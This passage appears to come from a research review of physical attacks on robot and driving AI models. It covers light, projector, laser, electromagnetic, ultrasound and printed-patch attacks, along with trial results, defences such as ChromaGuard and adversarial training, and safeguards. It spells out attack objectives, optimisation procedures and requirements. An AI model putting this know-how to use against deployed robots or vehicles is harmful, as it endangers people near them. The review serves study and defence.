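A laser aimed at the lens adds light that doesn't depend on the surface being filmed, so it can swamp the sensor whatever is on the table. Other attacks add no light and instead interfere with the camera's stabiliser or the cable that carries the image. The VLA safety survey by Li and colleagues describes such attacks as corrupting the data before any digital processing. Someone looking at the table may notice nothing wrong, and a second camera may still record a normal picture.

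Cameras also adjust their own exposure. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, lists this among the conditions a physical attack must survive. The adjustment can cancel much of a uniform change in brightness, but it may help an attacker who uses a small bright spot, because the camera darkens the rest of the picture.

### Room lights and navigation robots

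In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) attacked two policies that steer a mobile robot through a home using camera images and a written instruction. SPOC learned by copying shortest paths, and FLaRe is a version of SPOC trained further with reinforcement learning. The robot had to find an object, find and pick up an object, or visit every room. All the experiments ran in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household interiors, and none used a physical robot.

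The attacker controls the brightness of a single light that illuminates the whole scene. In the static attack, the brightness stays the same throughout an episode. To choose it, the attacker runs the robot once with the light slightly brighter and once with it slightly darker, and scores each run:

J = Σ (t/T) · d(t)

Here d(t) is the robot's distance from its goal at step t, and T is the number of steps in the run. Later distances count for more because the robot has less chance to correct a late error. A distance of 4 metres adds 1 to the score a quarter of the way through the run and 4 at the end. The attacker moves the brightness towards the setting that produced the worse of the two runs, occasionally reverses direction to avoid getting stuck, and stops as soon as the robot fails.

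The dynamic attack switches the light on and off during the episode, using the brightness from the static attack whenever the light is on. At each step, the software computes what the policy would do with the light on and with it off. It flips the switch if doing so would turn the robot further from the straight line to its goal.

The attack success rate in the table is the share of episodes solved in normal light that the robot fails under attack. "Random switching" uses as many switches as the dynamic attack, but at arbitrary moments.

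| Policy and task | Random brightness | Static attack | Random switching | Dynamic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find an object | 23.23% | 60.38% | 85.85% | 96.23% |
| SPOC, fetch an object | 75.00% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SPOC, visit every room | 23.75% | 52.44% | 69.51% | 70.73% |
| FLaRe, find an object | 12.20% | 47.27% | 47.88% | 52.73% |
| FLaRe, fetch an object | 17.27% | 68.81% | 74.31% | 93.58% |
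| FLaRe, visit every room | 15.08% | 57.48% | 70.08% | 74.80% |

Random brightness succeeded in 12.2% to 75.0% of episodes, and the optimised static attack in 47.27% to 100%. Both maximums come from SPOC's fetching task, where every figure is a multiple of 12.5% and so may be based on as few as eight solved episodes. Without that task, the ranges are 12.2% to 23.75% and 47.27% to 68.81%.

#### Fragility, skill and chance

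The attack success rate may overstate how fragile the policies are to random brightness changes, which take no skill to make, because it counts newly failed episodes but not newly solved ones. Suppose SPOC solves 100 of 200 episodes in normal light. Under a new brightness, it fails 23 of those but solves 20 that it failed before. The attack success rate is 23%, but SPOC's overall success rate has dropped by only 1.5 percentage points.

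In a preliminary experiment, Chenyang Li and colleagues ran SPOC on 200 episodes at each of many brightness levels, from complete darkness to beyond the range used in the attack. Its success rate varied by less than ten percentage points, with no trend towards failure in dim or bright light, so some of the 23% is probably ordinary variation between runs. The reported percentages also suggest this. A rate of 23.23% fits 23 failures among 99 solved episodes, while 60.38% fits 64 among 106, so SPOC apparently solved different numbers of the same 200 episodes in different experiments.

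Variation between runs also inflates the result for the static attack, which gets many attempts at each episode while the random baseline gets one. If the robot had a 3% chance of failing any run for reasons unrelated to the light, 20 runs would produce at least one failure 46% of the time. A fairer comparison would try as many random light levels as the search does and keep the worst result. Repeating the whole search with the light unchanged would show how many failures come from chance. The paper reports neither test. It reports that simpler scoring rules changed the static attack's success against FLaRe by less than 5 points, which suggests that the number of attempts matters more than how well the attacker chooses each one.

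Choosing when to switch the light added 19 points over random switching when FLaRe fetched objects, but only 0 to 10 points on the other tasks. The attack also needs many switches. When limited to three per episode, it succeeded against SPOC in 65.09% of object searches, barely more than with steady light. A light that keeps going on and off would alert anyone at home, and the attacker would also need to know the robot's position and heading and be able to query its policy at every step.

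### A coloured lamp over the workspace

A lamp attack on VLA arms appeared in July 2026. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, put a spotlight at a fixed point beside the workspace, aimed it at the centre, and searched for the colour, brightness, height and beam width that did the most damage. The lamp stays the same for every task. The attacker can watch the robot but knows nothing about its model, and scores each setting by:

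average deviation + 2 · final deviation + 5 · failure

The deviations measure how far the gripper is from its normal path, and "failure" is 1 if the robot doesn't complete the task and 0 if it does. The software tries 300 settings, the first 50 at random and the rest guided by the scores so far.

The main target was SmolVLA, a small VLA designed for affordable robots. The table gives success rates in LIBERO, where the simulator rendered the lamp's light, shadows and reflections.

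| Suite | SmolVLA, normal light | SmolVLA, random lamp | SmolVLA, optimised lamp | OpenVLA, normal light | OpenVLA, optimised lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 84.0% | 1.6% |
| Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 64.8% | 11.2% |
| Long | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% | 54.8% | 10.4% |

A lamp with random settings turned between 62% and 91% of SmolVLA's normal successes into failures, so its weakness here is mostly a general fragility to lighting changes. Random noise explained very little of the effect of UADA's patches, by contrast. Optimising the lamp had more effect on the size of SmolVLA's errors than on whether it failed. On LIBERO-Long, the gripper strayed an average of 18.5 centimetres from its normal path in failures with random lamps and 36.3 centimetres in failures with the optimised one.

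The random lamps covered every colour and a wide range of brightness, so many were very different from ordinary household light. SmolVLA had also trained on LIBERO images with no variation in lighting. Watanabe and colleagues conclude from results like these that current VLAs generalise so poorly that almost any disturbance would make them fail, so their failures under sophisticated attacks reveal little. This is a fair warning about attacks that aim only at failure, but it goes too far for redirection attacks, because random patterns hardly ever made a robot complete the attacker's task.

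Searching for the worst settings made more difference with a milder light. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) searched for the worst position, size and strength of a round spot of light that fades from its centre to its edge. OpenVLA's average failure rate in LIBERO was 23.5% without the spot, 38% with random spots and about 63% with the worst ones.

#### The lamp on a real arm

Watanabe's group then tested the lamp on an SO-101 arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. In one task, the arm had to put a red ball into a black bin. In the other, it had to pick the red or the blue ball, as instructed. The cameras' automatic exposure and colour balance stayed on and didn't neutralise the attack. The researchers generated several red, green and blue settings for the lamp in simulation and kept the one that worked best on the arm.

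The table shows success rates for the original policies and for policies retrained in two ways, explained below. Each rate comes from 40 trials on the one-ball task or 80 on the two-ball task.

| Policy | Training | One ball, normal | One ball, lamp | Two balls, normal | Two balls, lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Original | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| SmolVLA | All colours varied | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
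| SmolVLA | ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| π0.5 | Original | 77.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% | 18.8% |
| π0.5 | All colours varied | 77.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| π0.5 | ChromaGuard | 80.0% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 55.0% |

This is good evidence that a coloured lamp can stop a real VLA arm, and it includes the normal success rates that several printed-patch trials lack. But the researchers didn't try a random lamp on the arm. Given the simulated results, an ordinary coloured spotlight would probably have caused many of the same failures.

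#### Training that teaches a robot to ignore colour

One remedy is to randomly vary the colours of the training images so that the policy learns to cope with any light. This appeared to solve the problem in simulation, where SmolVLA's success rate under the optimised lamp rose from zero to between 47.2% and 93.2%, depending on the suite, close to its normal level on each.

After retraining, SmolVLA's success on the two-ball task in normal light fell from 78.8% to 48.8%, and 90.2% of the failures came from grasping the wrong ball. The retrained policy had learned to ignore colour. On black-and-white images in LIBERO, it did about as well as in colour, while the original policy scored 0% to 10%. The standard LIBERO tests didn't reveal this problem because their tasks seldom depend on colour alone.

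ChromaGuard, the alternative from Watanabe and colleagues, varies brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness during training but leaves hue unchanged, so red objects stay red. SmolVLA trained this way succeeded in 88.8% of two-ball trials under the lamp. When the balls were red and pink, it succeeded in 72.5% of trials, compared with 20.0% for the original policy.

The result for π0.5 is less informative. With ChromaGuard, it succeeded in 51.3% of two-ball trials in normal light, about what guessing would achieve, and it chose the wrong ball in every failure. Its 55.0% success rate under the lamp therefore can't show that the defence preserved colour vision. The researchers also tested ChromaGuard against a lamp chosen without regard to the defence, and did not test a light that changes during the task.

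### Projected patterns

No 2026 study appears to focus on attacking a VLA arm with projected patterns or shadows. The nearest evidence is a projector trial in *Phantom Menace*, a study described below that compared several ways of interfering with a robot's sensors.

Work on image understanding gives some reason to think patterned light could be effective. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, optimised a coloured triangle of light to make models misread a picture. On 300 photographs of everyday scenes, it cut the accuracy of four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, from 93–98% to 11–36%. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images, fell from 68% to 24%. These tests used software to blend the triangle into the photographs.

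Zhao and colleagues also projected triangles onto real objects and filmed them for a few seconds with a phone on a tripod. Some models then misidentified the objects, though for captioning and question answering the paper shows only selected examples. The tests didn't involve a robot or require any model to produce an action. The search also fits a new triangle to each picture, whereas a light aimed at a robot's table would have to keep working while the arm moves through the beam and the wrist camera changes its view. The study shows that projected light can change what a model recognises, but not that it can control a robot or even stop one.

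### Interfering with the camera

Lu, Chen and colleagues, in *Phantom Menace*, presented at the AI conference AAAI 2026, tested eight attacks that inject physical signals into a robot's sensors. Six target its cameras:

- Laser blinding saturates the sensor, so part or all of the picture becomes too bright to show anything.
- Light projection casts a false image onto the scene or directly onto the lens.
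- Laser colour strips exploit the fact that many cameras record an image line by line. A flickering laser colours some lines and not others.
- Electromagnetic colour strips come from interference with the link between camera and computer. When lines go missing, the computer decodes the colours of the following lines wrongly.
- Electromagnetic truncation disrupts the same link so that parts of different frames end up joined together.
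- Ultrasound blur shakes the motion sensor in a stabilised camera. The stabiliser corrects for movement that didn't happen and blurs the picture.

The other two attacks target the microphone, by drowning out the user's instruction or adding words to it. An attacker can turn any of the eight on and off, unlike a printed patch. All eight are meant to make the robot fail, rather than to steer it to a chosen object.

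#### From recordings to simulation

Xuancun Lu and colleagues call their method "Real-Sim-Real". For laser blinding and light projection, they recorded the pattern each attack produced in a real camera and added it to the simulator's images at different strengths. They based the other four camera attacks on models or effects described in earlier work: coloured bands for the laser-strip and electromagnetic-strip attacks, a misplaced join for truncation, and three kinds of motion blur for ultrasound. They ran the attacks at three strengths in LIBERO, then used the settings found there to guide trials on a real arm.

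Those trials used a Franka Panda arm with one camera facing the table and another on its wrist. The four policies were OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. The researchers fine-tuned each one on an hour of demonstrations and gave it the single task of picking up and placing a block. The arm attempted the task ten times in each condition.

Each cell below gives the average success rate across the four LIBERO suites at the greatest simulated strength, then the number of successes in ten trials on the arm.

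| Camera attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%, 5 | 97%, 8 | 94%, 10 | 86%, 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%, 0 | 48%, 0 | 53%, 0 | 61%, 0 |
| Light projection | 39%, 0 | 93%, 1 | 91%, 1 | 84%, 0 |
| Laser colour strips | 6%, 0 | 83%, 0 | 76%, 3 | 78%, 0 |
| Electromagnetic colour strips | 46%, 0 | 96%, 0 | 93%, 6 | 84%, 0 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 2%, 0 | 66%, 0 | 76%, 0 | 76%, 0 |
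| Ultrasound blur | 0%, 0 | 45%, 0 | 61%, 1 | 68%, 0 |

OpenVLA was by far the most vulnerable in simulation. The paper attributes the resilience of π0, π0-fast and OpenVLA-OFT to their use of several cameras and, for OpenVLA-OFT, also to information about the arm's own position. This is plausible, though the policies also differ in training and in how they generate actions. Attacks that left objects recognisable, such as light projection, did less harm than those that hid or scrambled them, and performance fell most on long tasks.

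#### The arm did worse than the simulator predicted

On the real arm, the three policies other than OpenVLA succeeded in 28 of 30 trials without an attack and in 12 of 180 with a camera attack. Each condition had only ten trials, too few to give a precise rate, since a policy that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of about 30%. But the combined drop is far too large to be due to chance, and it is the clearest evidence so far that interfering with a camera can disable a VLA on a physical robot.

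The table doesn't support the paper's description of the simulated and physical results as strongly aligned. Simulated light projection barely affected OpenVLA-OFT, π0 or π0-fast, but with physical projection on the arm, the three models together succeeded in 2 of 30 trials. Simulated electromagnetic strips also barely affected OpenVLA-OFT, but it failed every physical trial with them. The simulator underestimated these attacks, whereas attacks using printed patches and textured objects usually lost strength outside the simulator.

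One likely reason for the projection result is how the researchers modelled the projection. They recorded the pattern on a white background and added it to the image, which treats it as S in the equation above. Light that reflects off the scene belongs in A, so its effect depends on the colour of each surface and changes when the arm crosses the beam. It can also alter the camera's exposure. Another possible reason, which would apply to all six attacks, is that the policies tolerate little change of any kind because they were trained on an hour of demonstrations in one laboratory.

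A trial in which the projector cast plain white light would help to separate these explanations, but the paper reports none. Given the results with random lamps, plain white light alone could plausibly have stopped the arm. This kind of control matters less for truncation or severe blur, which no ordinary change in a room would produce.

Lu and colleagues observed dropped objects, collisions, wrong grasps and erratic movements during the attacks. They don't report how often each occurred, so the trials don't show how dangerous the failures are.

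The microphone results show that a policy can rely heavily on habit. With the instruction drowned out, OpenVLA-OFT still completed the arm's only task in 7 of 10 trials, presumably because the scene made the task obvious, while π0 completed it in none. When the attack added an order not to move, π0 ignored the order in 9 of 10 trials, and OpenVLA-OFT, which has an added language component, failed all 10.

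#### What the attacker would need

*Phantom Menace* assumes that the attacker knows neither the model nor the type of sensor. The first assumption is reasonable because none of the attacks uses the model's weights. The second is harder to accept. *SoK* (2025), a review of signal injection into sensors, classifies acoustic attacks as requiring detailed knowledge of the target, because the sound must match the sensor's resonant frequency. Electromagnetic attacks typically need to match a vulnerable frequency too.

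Aiming is also difficult. According to *SoK*, cheap portable lasers can affect a camera from more than 10 metres away, but keeping the beam on a distant sensor often requires a fixed set-up. A stationary camera above a table would be a feasible target, but a wrist camera would be much harder to hit because it turns and moves with the gripper, and the arm would often block the line of sight. The trials took place at close range in the researchers' own laboratory, with all the equipment arranged around the robot.

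#### What adversarial training recovered

As a defence, the researchers trained the policies further on data in which 30% contained simulated camera attacks of random type and strength. The table shows OpenVLA's average success over the four LIBERO suites at medium attack strength.

| Condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.5% | 73.7% |
| Laser blinding | 52.5% | 70.4% |
| Light projection | 42.5% | 45.2% |
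| Laser colour strips | 24.4% | 68.2% |
| Electromagnetic colour strips | 42.6% | 61.6% |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 4.2% | 15.6% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0.1% | 44.4% |

The training recovered most of the success rate OpenVLA had lost to the laser attacks and more than half of what it had lost to blur, but it did little against projection and truncation. The other policies had lost less. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under blur, for instance, rose from 68.4% to 96.5%. Averaged over all four policies, the success rate without an attack fell by about 1.4 percentage points.

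The policies were trained on the same six simulated attacks they were later tested on, so the results don't show robustness to "out-of-distribution" disturbances (ones unlike the training data), as the paper claims. Training on five attacks and testing on the sixth would have shown whether the protection extends to anything new. The researchers didn't test the defended policies on the arm, where the undefended ones had failed under attacks that looked nearly harmless in simulation. They also didn't check whether the defended policies had stopped using colour, the side effect that Watanabe's group found. Such a policy could still score normally on LIBERO, so the small loss in clean performance doesn't rule this out.

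## Tests outside the laboratory

The trials on physical robots in the previous sections all took place in settings that the researchers controlled, not in homes, warehouses, factories or public places. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* lists 58 records of attack research up to August 15, 2026, and labels each with the kind of test used. Of the first 40, 18 list only simulation, 12 list a real robot, and ten have other labels such as "physical scenes". None of the 40 labels mentions a home, workplace or public place, but the labels are brief and may omit details of where a test took place.

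The survey's advice on testing also doesn't cover field tests. It recommends starting in a simulator, then adding realistic sensing, and finally using a real robot that acts on its own observations. For high-risk tests, it suggests safety cages, low speeds and forces, soft targets and a separate emergency stop. These precautions are sensible, but they make the experiment a bench test. A field test would need a robot doing its normal job, an owner who agreed to the attack, and some way to protect people nearby.

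These studies include no field tests or reported incidents, but attacks may still have happened. The survey warns that its counts measure what researchers study, not how often attacks occur. Academic papers are also a poor place to look for incidents, because a company whose robot drops a box has little reason to suspect that a nearby poster caused it, and may not publish anything if it does.

The closest evidence comes from cars, because researchers have tried printed attacks on models that people can buy.

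### Road-sign attacks on four commercial cars

The early sticker attacks targeted image classifiers and detectors, not complete vehicles. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested later versions on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They presented the study in February 2025 at NDSS, a computer-security conference. Each car had a system that recognises road signs through a camera and displays them to the driver. The paper names five possible models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but not which four the researchers used. (The lead author, Ningfei Wang, is not one of the Wangs in the earlier sections.)

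The attacks aimed to hide a sign from the car. Ningfei Wang and colleagues chose three that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2, from Eykholt's group, and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them with advice from the original authors. They used each attack against two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, to make patterns for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign, which gave six patterns for each sign.

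The researchers tested the patterns on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. One of them drove towards the sign from about 50 metres away at 5 miles an hour, the car park's speed limit, three times for each pattern. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed-limit sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

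| Car | Sign | Attacked runs in which the sign was hidden | Keeps the sign in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 18 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 6 of 18 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 18 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 18 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 18 | Yes |

All six successes came from two patterns, which hid the stop sign from C2 every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. The original figures also predicted poorly which attacks would work. One of the two successful patterns came from RP2, which had the lowest reported transfer rate, at 18.9%. FTE had the highest, at 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, but it failed against all four cars in this test.

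Three runs are too few to establish how well the attack works for any single combination of car and pattern. An attack that fails all three could still have a true success rate of about 70%. The researchers were concerned that the light would change if they took the time to do more runs.

They also estimate that their results apply to "at least 33.2%" of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high because it counts every car sold by the five brands on their list, but they tested only one model from each of four brands.

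The test used ordinary commercial cars, which made it more realistic than running a detector on a video. It wasn't a field test, because the researchers placed the signs, chose the weather and kept everyone else away. They measured only what the car displayed, not whether a driver or an automatic system would have reacted wrongly.

#### Signs that stay in memory

The researchers noticed that a car could keep displaying a stop sign until it had passed the sign. To test this, they parked each car in front of a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object between frames, typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds. These cars apparently stored the sign's location and cleared it only after passing that point.

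This makes a sign harder to hide, because one successful detection during the approach is enough for the car to display it. It makes a false sign easier to plant, because the car has to detect it only once. Suppose the car has m separate chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability f. Over the whole approach, the probabilities are:

hiding a real sign: fᵐ
planting a false sign: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

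If an attack has an independent 50% chance of working in each of five frames, the attacker has a 3% chance of hiding a real sign, which requires success in every frame, and a 97% chance of planting a fake one, which requires success in only one. Averaging over all the frames would give a success rate of 50% for both attacks.

The number of chances depends on speed:

m = d / (v · t)

Here d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is its speed, and t is the time it needs to store a detection. If d is 50 metres and t is one second, the car has about 22 chances to store a detection at 5 miles an hour but fewer than 4 at 30. An attack with a 90% probability of success at each chance would hide the sign throughout about 9% of approaches at the lower speed and 68% at the higher one. For cars with this kind of memory, the slow rooftop test was probably harder for the attacker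 than normal traffic would be.

Ningfei Wang and colleagues then printed the attacks, measured them outdoors on research detectors, and used a version of the formula that lets f vary with distance. The table compares the average success rate per frame with the calculated rate for a whole approach at 25 to 35 miles an hour. The transfer figures are averages over six detectors.

| Attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, whole approach |
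|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack can fail because it is weak over one part of the approach. In the white-box setting, RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. SIB also has a version that plants false signs. Its calculated success rate over a whole approach was 87.6% in the white-box setting and 64.2% with transfer, well above the rates for hiding a sign.

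These whole-approach figures are calculated as if each chance were independent, but in practice the same sheet in the same light is likely to succeed or fail several times in a row. The formula therefore probably underestimates how often an attacker can hide a sign and overestimates how often an attacker can plant a false one.

Memory also can't explain most of the difference between cars. None of the attacks fooled C1, which had no lasting memory of signs, while C2, the only car they did fool, had one. Ningfei Wang and colleagues reasonably call memory one potential major factor, but a simpler explanation for many of the failed attacks is that the cars' recognition models differ from the two public detectors used to build the patterns.

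### Printed patches and vision-language driving models

The sign-recognition systems in those cars do a much narrower job than a VLA. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) attacked models that are closer to VLAs. These models receive a picture of the road and a question, then answer in words. Developers have started to use them for perception and planning in self-driving systems. Guo and colleagues say that earlier attacks on these models changed the image digitally in ways that an attacker could not reproduce on a real road.

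PhysPatch is designed to make a model report a stop sign that isn't there. It first uses an image-and-text model to find a plausible surface for the patch, such as an object already in the scene. It then adjusts the patch's shape and pattern so that three versions of CLIP, used as surrogates, represent the whole picture more like a picture of a stop sign. In the main digital tests, the patch covered about 1% of the image and changed each colour value by at most 16 of 255 levels. When asked what was most likely to affect the car's next decision, GPT-4o described a stop sign in 40.3% of 992 altered road pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 14.5%.

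For the physical test, the researchers chose ten scenes on residential and ordinary roads. They optimised the patches over random changes of view and light, penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce, printed the patches, and photographed the scenes with a phone. They gave the photographs to four general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, which produced this number of successful attacks in ten scenes:

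| Model | Patch pasted digitally | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 2 |

The printed patches succeeded in 8 of 40 cases, compared with 15 of 40 for the digital ones. Ten scenes are too few to measure the drop precisely, but the success rate fell for all four models. The 2024 trial on the UR10e arm did not directly compare digital and printed patches. An older patch method, IAP, never succeeded in either condition, so a sheet of paper in the scene probably wasn't enough alone to make the models report a stop sign.

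The researchers chose scenes on real roads, placed the patches, took the photographs and removed the patches after testing. The test did not involve a self-driving system, and no vehicle encountered a patch, though the paper describes the test as a real-world attack on self-driving systems based on these models. The researchers also left out two specialised driving models, DriveLM and Dolphins, because they considered them too closely fitted to particular datasets.

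The models also never acted on their answers. In a separate digital test, the researchers asked them to choose between braking, accelerating, turning and going straight. GPT-4o chose an action because of the false stop sign in 37.4% of cases. The false sign can therefore affect a driving decision, but a moving car would take new pictures as it approached, and some of those might correct the mistake. Guo and colleagues report that the printed patches still worked after slight changes in light and viewpoint, but much larger changes occur as a car approaches a sign.

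### What carries over to a robot arm

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, give a useful way to compare a car with an arm. They write the image that reaches the model as:

x_adv = x + R( M(δ), c )

Here x is the normal image and δ is the pattern the attacker designed. M turns the pattern into a physical object, for example by printing it. R is the camera's recording of that object under conditions c, which include light, weather, viewing angle and distance. The attacker makes the object once, but the camera records it again in every frame.

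As a car approaches a sign, c changes continuously. At 30 miles an hour, the car covers the last 50 metres in less than four seconds, and the sign grows in the image throughout. With a robot arm and a fixed camera, c may hardly change during a whole task.

This gives the arm fewer chances to get a good image. It also means the attack's success may depend heavily on one arrangement of patch, lamp and camera. An attacker who finds a position that works can reuse it, but one who has to guess may fail in every frame. Fifty trials with one camera position therefore show how reliable the attack is in that position, but very little about how it would perform in another workshop.

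The original OpenVLA doesn't benefit from memory because it uses only the current image. If someone puts down a patch halfway through a task, the policy can't use earlier images. Engineers could add a memory of where objects are. The formulas for road signs suggest that it would then be harder to hide an object the robot had already detected, but a single false detection could persist. The arm trials in the previous sections don't show how large either effect would be. A patch that is present from the start would also leave the robot with no clean image to remember.

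The car makers keep their recognition models secret, so the attackers had to rely on transfer from other models. The low success rate on the rooftop is therefore relevant to a robot with a private policy, but it offers little reassurance about one that runs published weights, which an attacker can study directly.

Printing losses apply to both. Jiakai Wang and colleagues explain that a low-resolution printer loses part of the pattern, and that smooth paper preserves it better than rough paper. These losses may matter less for OpenVLA, because its small input image loses the finest detail too.

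The consequences of a successful attack also differ. In the rooftop study, it removed a sign from the display, but the driver could still see the road. A VLA's output goes to the motors, so only the equipment and people around the policy can limit the damage.

### Safeguards around a working robot

Factory robots usually work under protections that success rates from laboratory tabletop tests don't reflect. Some of these protections could stop an attack from changing the robot's movement, while others would only make a wrong movement less harmful.

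The most direct evidence is on extra cameras, and it is mixed. In simulation, the patterned ball did about half as much harm to π0 when it was visible to only one of the model's three cameras. But the arm in *Phantom Menace* had two cameras, and interference with the camera signal still stopped its policies in nearly every trial. Liu and colleagues designed the patch they placed under objects to work in two camera views at once. More cameras help if the attack misses one of them and the policy can do the task with the remaining images. Without a test, a company can't assume the policy can do that.

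Limits on a robot's speed and force protect people whatever caused it to move. *RoboJailBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences for robots, identifies ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 as the foundational safety standards for industrial robots. They specify how to design and install robots and their work areas to reduce the risk to people. The energy of a moving arm is ½mv², so cutting its speed from 1 metre a second to 0.25 reduces that energy by a factor of 16.

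A limit on speed or force doesn't help the robot complete its task, so the failure rate under attack could stay the same while the danger fell sharply. It also doesn't detect whether the robot is holding the right object. An arm that picks up a knife instead of a carrot, as in the *TRAP* trials, may stay within every such limit. Because the arm trials mostly counted failed or redirected tasks, they provide no direct evidence of how much these limits would reduce injuries.

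Software can also check each action before the arm carries it out. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, 46 of the 61 defence records cover the stage where a model's output becomes an action. The survey describes these safeguards but doesn't compare how well they resist patches. It notes that large models may be too slow to check every movement, and suggests running quick geometric checks at every step and slower semantic checks less often. It also warns that a checker can fail along with the policy if both rely on the same false information. Wang, Xu and Li's comparison of camera images with joint sensors avoids this problem, but their trial on a physical arm covered only one task.

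A human supervisor could notice that the arm is heading for the wrong object and press the emergency stop. In the bread-and-basket trial, the arm started moving again as soon as the researchers removed the printed patch, so a supervisor who recognised the cause could have ended that attack immediately. The cause may be hard to recognise, since the patches look like ordinary pictures. Supervision is also likely to work less well when errors are fast or subtle, such as a grasp that goes wrong within a second, or when one person watches many robots. None of the arm trials measured how quickly or how often a supervisor would step in.

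Some attackers may want the robot to stop. The survey cites FreezeVLA, which uses adversarial images to make a VLA stop acting, and another attack that exploits a robot's safety rules to make it stop repeatedly. A monitor that halts the arm whenever it detects something suspicious could let an attacker get the same result with a simpler patch. Engineers on a production line would therefore need to measure how many attacks the monitor catches, how often the robot stops without an attack, and how quickly it recovers.

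## What the trials have in common and where they differ

The tables below compare 13 trials of attacks on physical robots. The first describes the set-ups, and the second gives the results. A dash marks a detail that is missing or unclear in the main account of a trial, though a supplement or video may supply it.

| Trial | Robot and policy | Camera | What the attacker had | Patch or object size |
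|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | UR10e, OpenVLA | One fixed | OpenVLA's weights | — |
| Lu and colleagues | — | — | Another model's weights | — |
| Xiaofei Wang and colleagues | ROKAE, OpenVLA | One overhead | The policy's gradients and attention maps | 18 × 18 cm |
| Zhang and colleagues | PiPER, OpenVLA | — | The policy's weights | — |
| Wang, Xu and Li | WidowX, OpenVLA | — | OpenVLA's weights, version unclear | — |
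| *TRAP* | Franka, GraspVLA | Front and side | The policy's weights | 20 × 20 cm and 57 × 43 cm |
| Ye and colleagues | SO-101, a VLA with no reasoning stage | — | The policy's weights | — |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | Franka | One fixed | Weights or outputs, unclear which | — |
| Chen and colleagues | Franka | One | Weights | Size of the handled objects |
| Yang and colleagues | Aloha, RDT and π0 | Three in simulation | Repeated runs of the policy | Ball, 3 cm radius |
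| Lee and colleagues | Fetch, a small reaching policy | One on the wrist | Weights | — |
| Watanabe and colleagues | SO-101, SmolVLA and π0.5 | Fixed and wrist | A view of the robot | Lamp |
| *Phantom Menace* | Franka, four VLAs | Fixed and wrist | No access to the model | Signal equipment |

The last three columns of the second table give the rate at which the robot failed its instructed task, except in entries marked "redirected". Where a paper reports success rates, they have been converted to failure rates.

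| Trial | Conditions varied | Attacked trials | No attack | Control | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | — | 100 | — | — | Over 43% |
| Lu and colleagues | Patch position | "3 times" | — | — | 100% |
| Xiaofei Wang and colleagues | — | 100 | 35% | — | 90% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Object position, camera angle and distance | 300 | 28% | — | 77% |
| Wang, Xu and Li | — | 20 | 5% | — | 75% |
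| *TRAP* | Objects on the larger print | 15, 50 and 50 | — | — | Redirected: 33%, 38% and 34% |
| Ye and colleagues | — | 15 for each of two patches | Redirected: 0% | — | Redirected: 27% and 53% |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | Patch present or absent | — | — | — | Arm stopped |
| Chen and colleagues | Positions in the scene | 100 per task | — | — | 67% to 68% |
| Yang and colleagues | — | — | RDT 57%, π0 40% | — | RDT 82%, π0 72% |
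| Lee and colleagues | Starting positions; light, motion and occlusion in further trials | 120 | — | — | 68% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | One-ball and two-ball tasks | 40 and 80 per policy | SmolVLA 33% and 21%, π0.5 23% and 53% | — | SmolVLA 100% and 79%, π0.5 75% and 81% |
| *Phantom Menace* | Six kinds of interference | 240 | 18% | — | 95% |

The tables leave out the printed patches of Liu and colleagues, because the main paper gives no success rates for them.

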